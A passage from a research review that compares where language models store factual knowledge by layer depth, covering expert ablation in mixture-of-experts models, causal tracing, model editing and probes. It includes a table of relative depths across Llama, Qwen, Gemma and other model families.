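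When Bandarkar and colleagues switched off about 20 of GLM's roughly 6,000 experts, the model got 48.0% of its previously correct answers wrong. Switching off slightly fewer experts in Qwen made 35.5% wrong. The share was about 5% for random sets of the same size and about 7% for experts selected for a different question. The selected experts were spread evenly over Qwen's layers and were only slightly more common at layers 26 to 40 in GLM. Because the researchers had excluded the first and last few layers, they could have found a concentration in the middle but not at either end.

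Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, got a more localized result by restoring the experts' combined output at the final position. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the effect was largest at layer 44 of 48. One of that layer's 128 experts accounted for about half the effect, but restoring its contribution never brought the right answer back to first place. An output this late can raise the answer's score almost directly, so the result need not conflict with the even spread of experts. In Mixtral, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, a broad band of middle layers was effective, and they chose layer 19 of 32 from within it. The two experts chosen by the router mattered together, and the single expert they selected did not stand out.

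### Comparing like with like

The table lists the best relative depths from studies that used comparable measurements or tested unusual models. Only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

| Measurement | Token position | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Other | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest sufficient subject vector | subject | 14% | 22% | – | – | Hochman and colleagues |
| MEMIT edits | last subject token | 3% to 13% | 25% to 36% | – | – | Park and Jo |
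| Clean vector restored | last subject token | – | – | – | GPT-2 XL: 31% | Meng and colleagues |
| Edits through a linear map | last subject token | – | – | – | GPT-J: 22% | Hernandez and colleagues |
| Probe for the answer's first token | last subject token | 75% | 75% | – | – | Ravfogel and colleagues |
| Subject's information blocked | subject | – | – | – | Mamba: 67% to 75% | Sen Sharma and colleagues |
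| Interval between months removed or swapped | final position | 48% to 55% | – | – | – | Arora and colleagues |
| Expert outputs restored | final position | – | 92% | – | Mixtral: 59% | Lu and colleagues |
| Probe for true and false facts, 7B models | one vector per statement | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | Jin and colleagues |
| Text classification, normalised vectors | average over tokens | 50% | 70% | 50% | – | Odonnat and colleagues |

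The results depend more on the measurement than on the model family. Llama's figures range from 3% to 75%, while the largest gap between Llama and Qwen in any one row is about 23 points.

The best-supported difference is that the signal builds up later in Qwen than in Llama. Qwen's figure is higher in three of the five rows that include both, and equal in the other two. Those two rows are the coarsest, since Jin and colleagues' figures cover six depths and Ravfogel and colleagues seem to have tested only four. Jin and colleagues' probes also improved later in Qwen, though they peaked at the same depth in both families. But these studies used three generations of Qwen, and none tested why it might differ from Llama.

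Gemma and Llama show no consistent difference in depth. They match in both rows that include them. The idiom probes do show a difference, but in Gemma those probes seem to detect vocabulary. In the linear probes for tense and truth, Gemma 2's higher divergences may reflect how confidently it answers.

The early attention effect in Qwen is well supported as a tracing result, because it appears in models of several sizes and with single-token subjects. The claim that Qwen stores its facts in early attention is much weaker, because GPT-J shows a similar effect and severing experiments point to the MLP sublayers in both families.

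All these comparisons use models with downloadable weights, because the experiments require activations or weights that outside researchers can rarely access in closed models. GPT-OSS-20B comes from a laboratory whose main models are closed, but Tikhomirova and Wulff tested it only on properties of words. Applying these depths to a closed model therefore requires assuming that it resembles the open ones, yet the best depth for editing differs by more than 20 percentage points even between two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.
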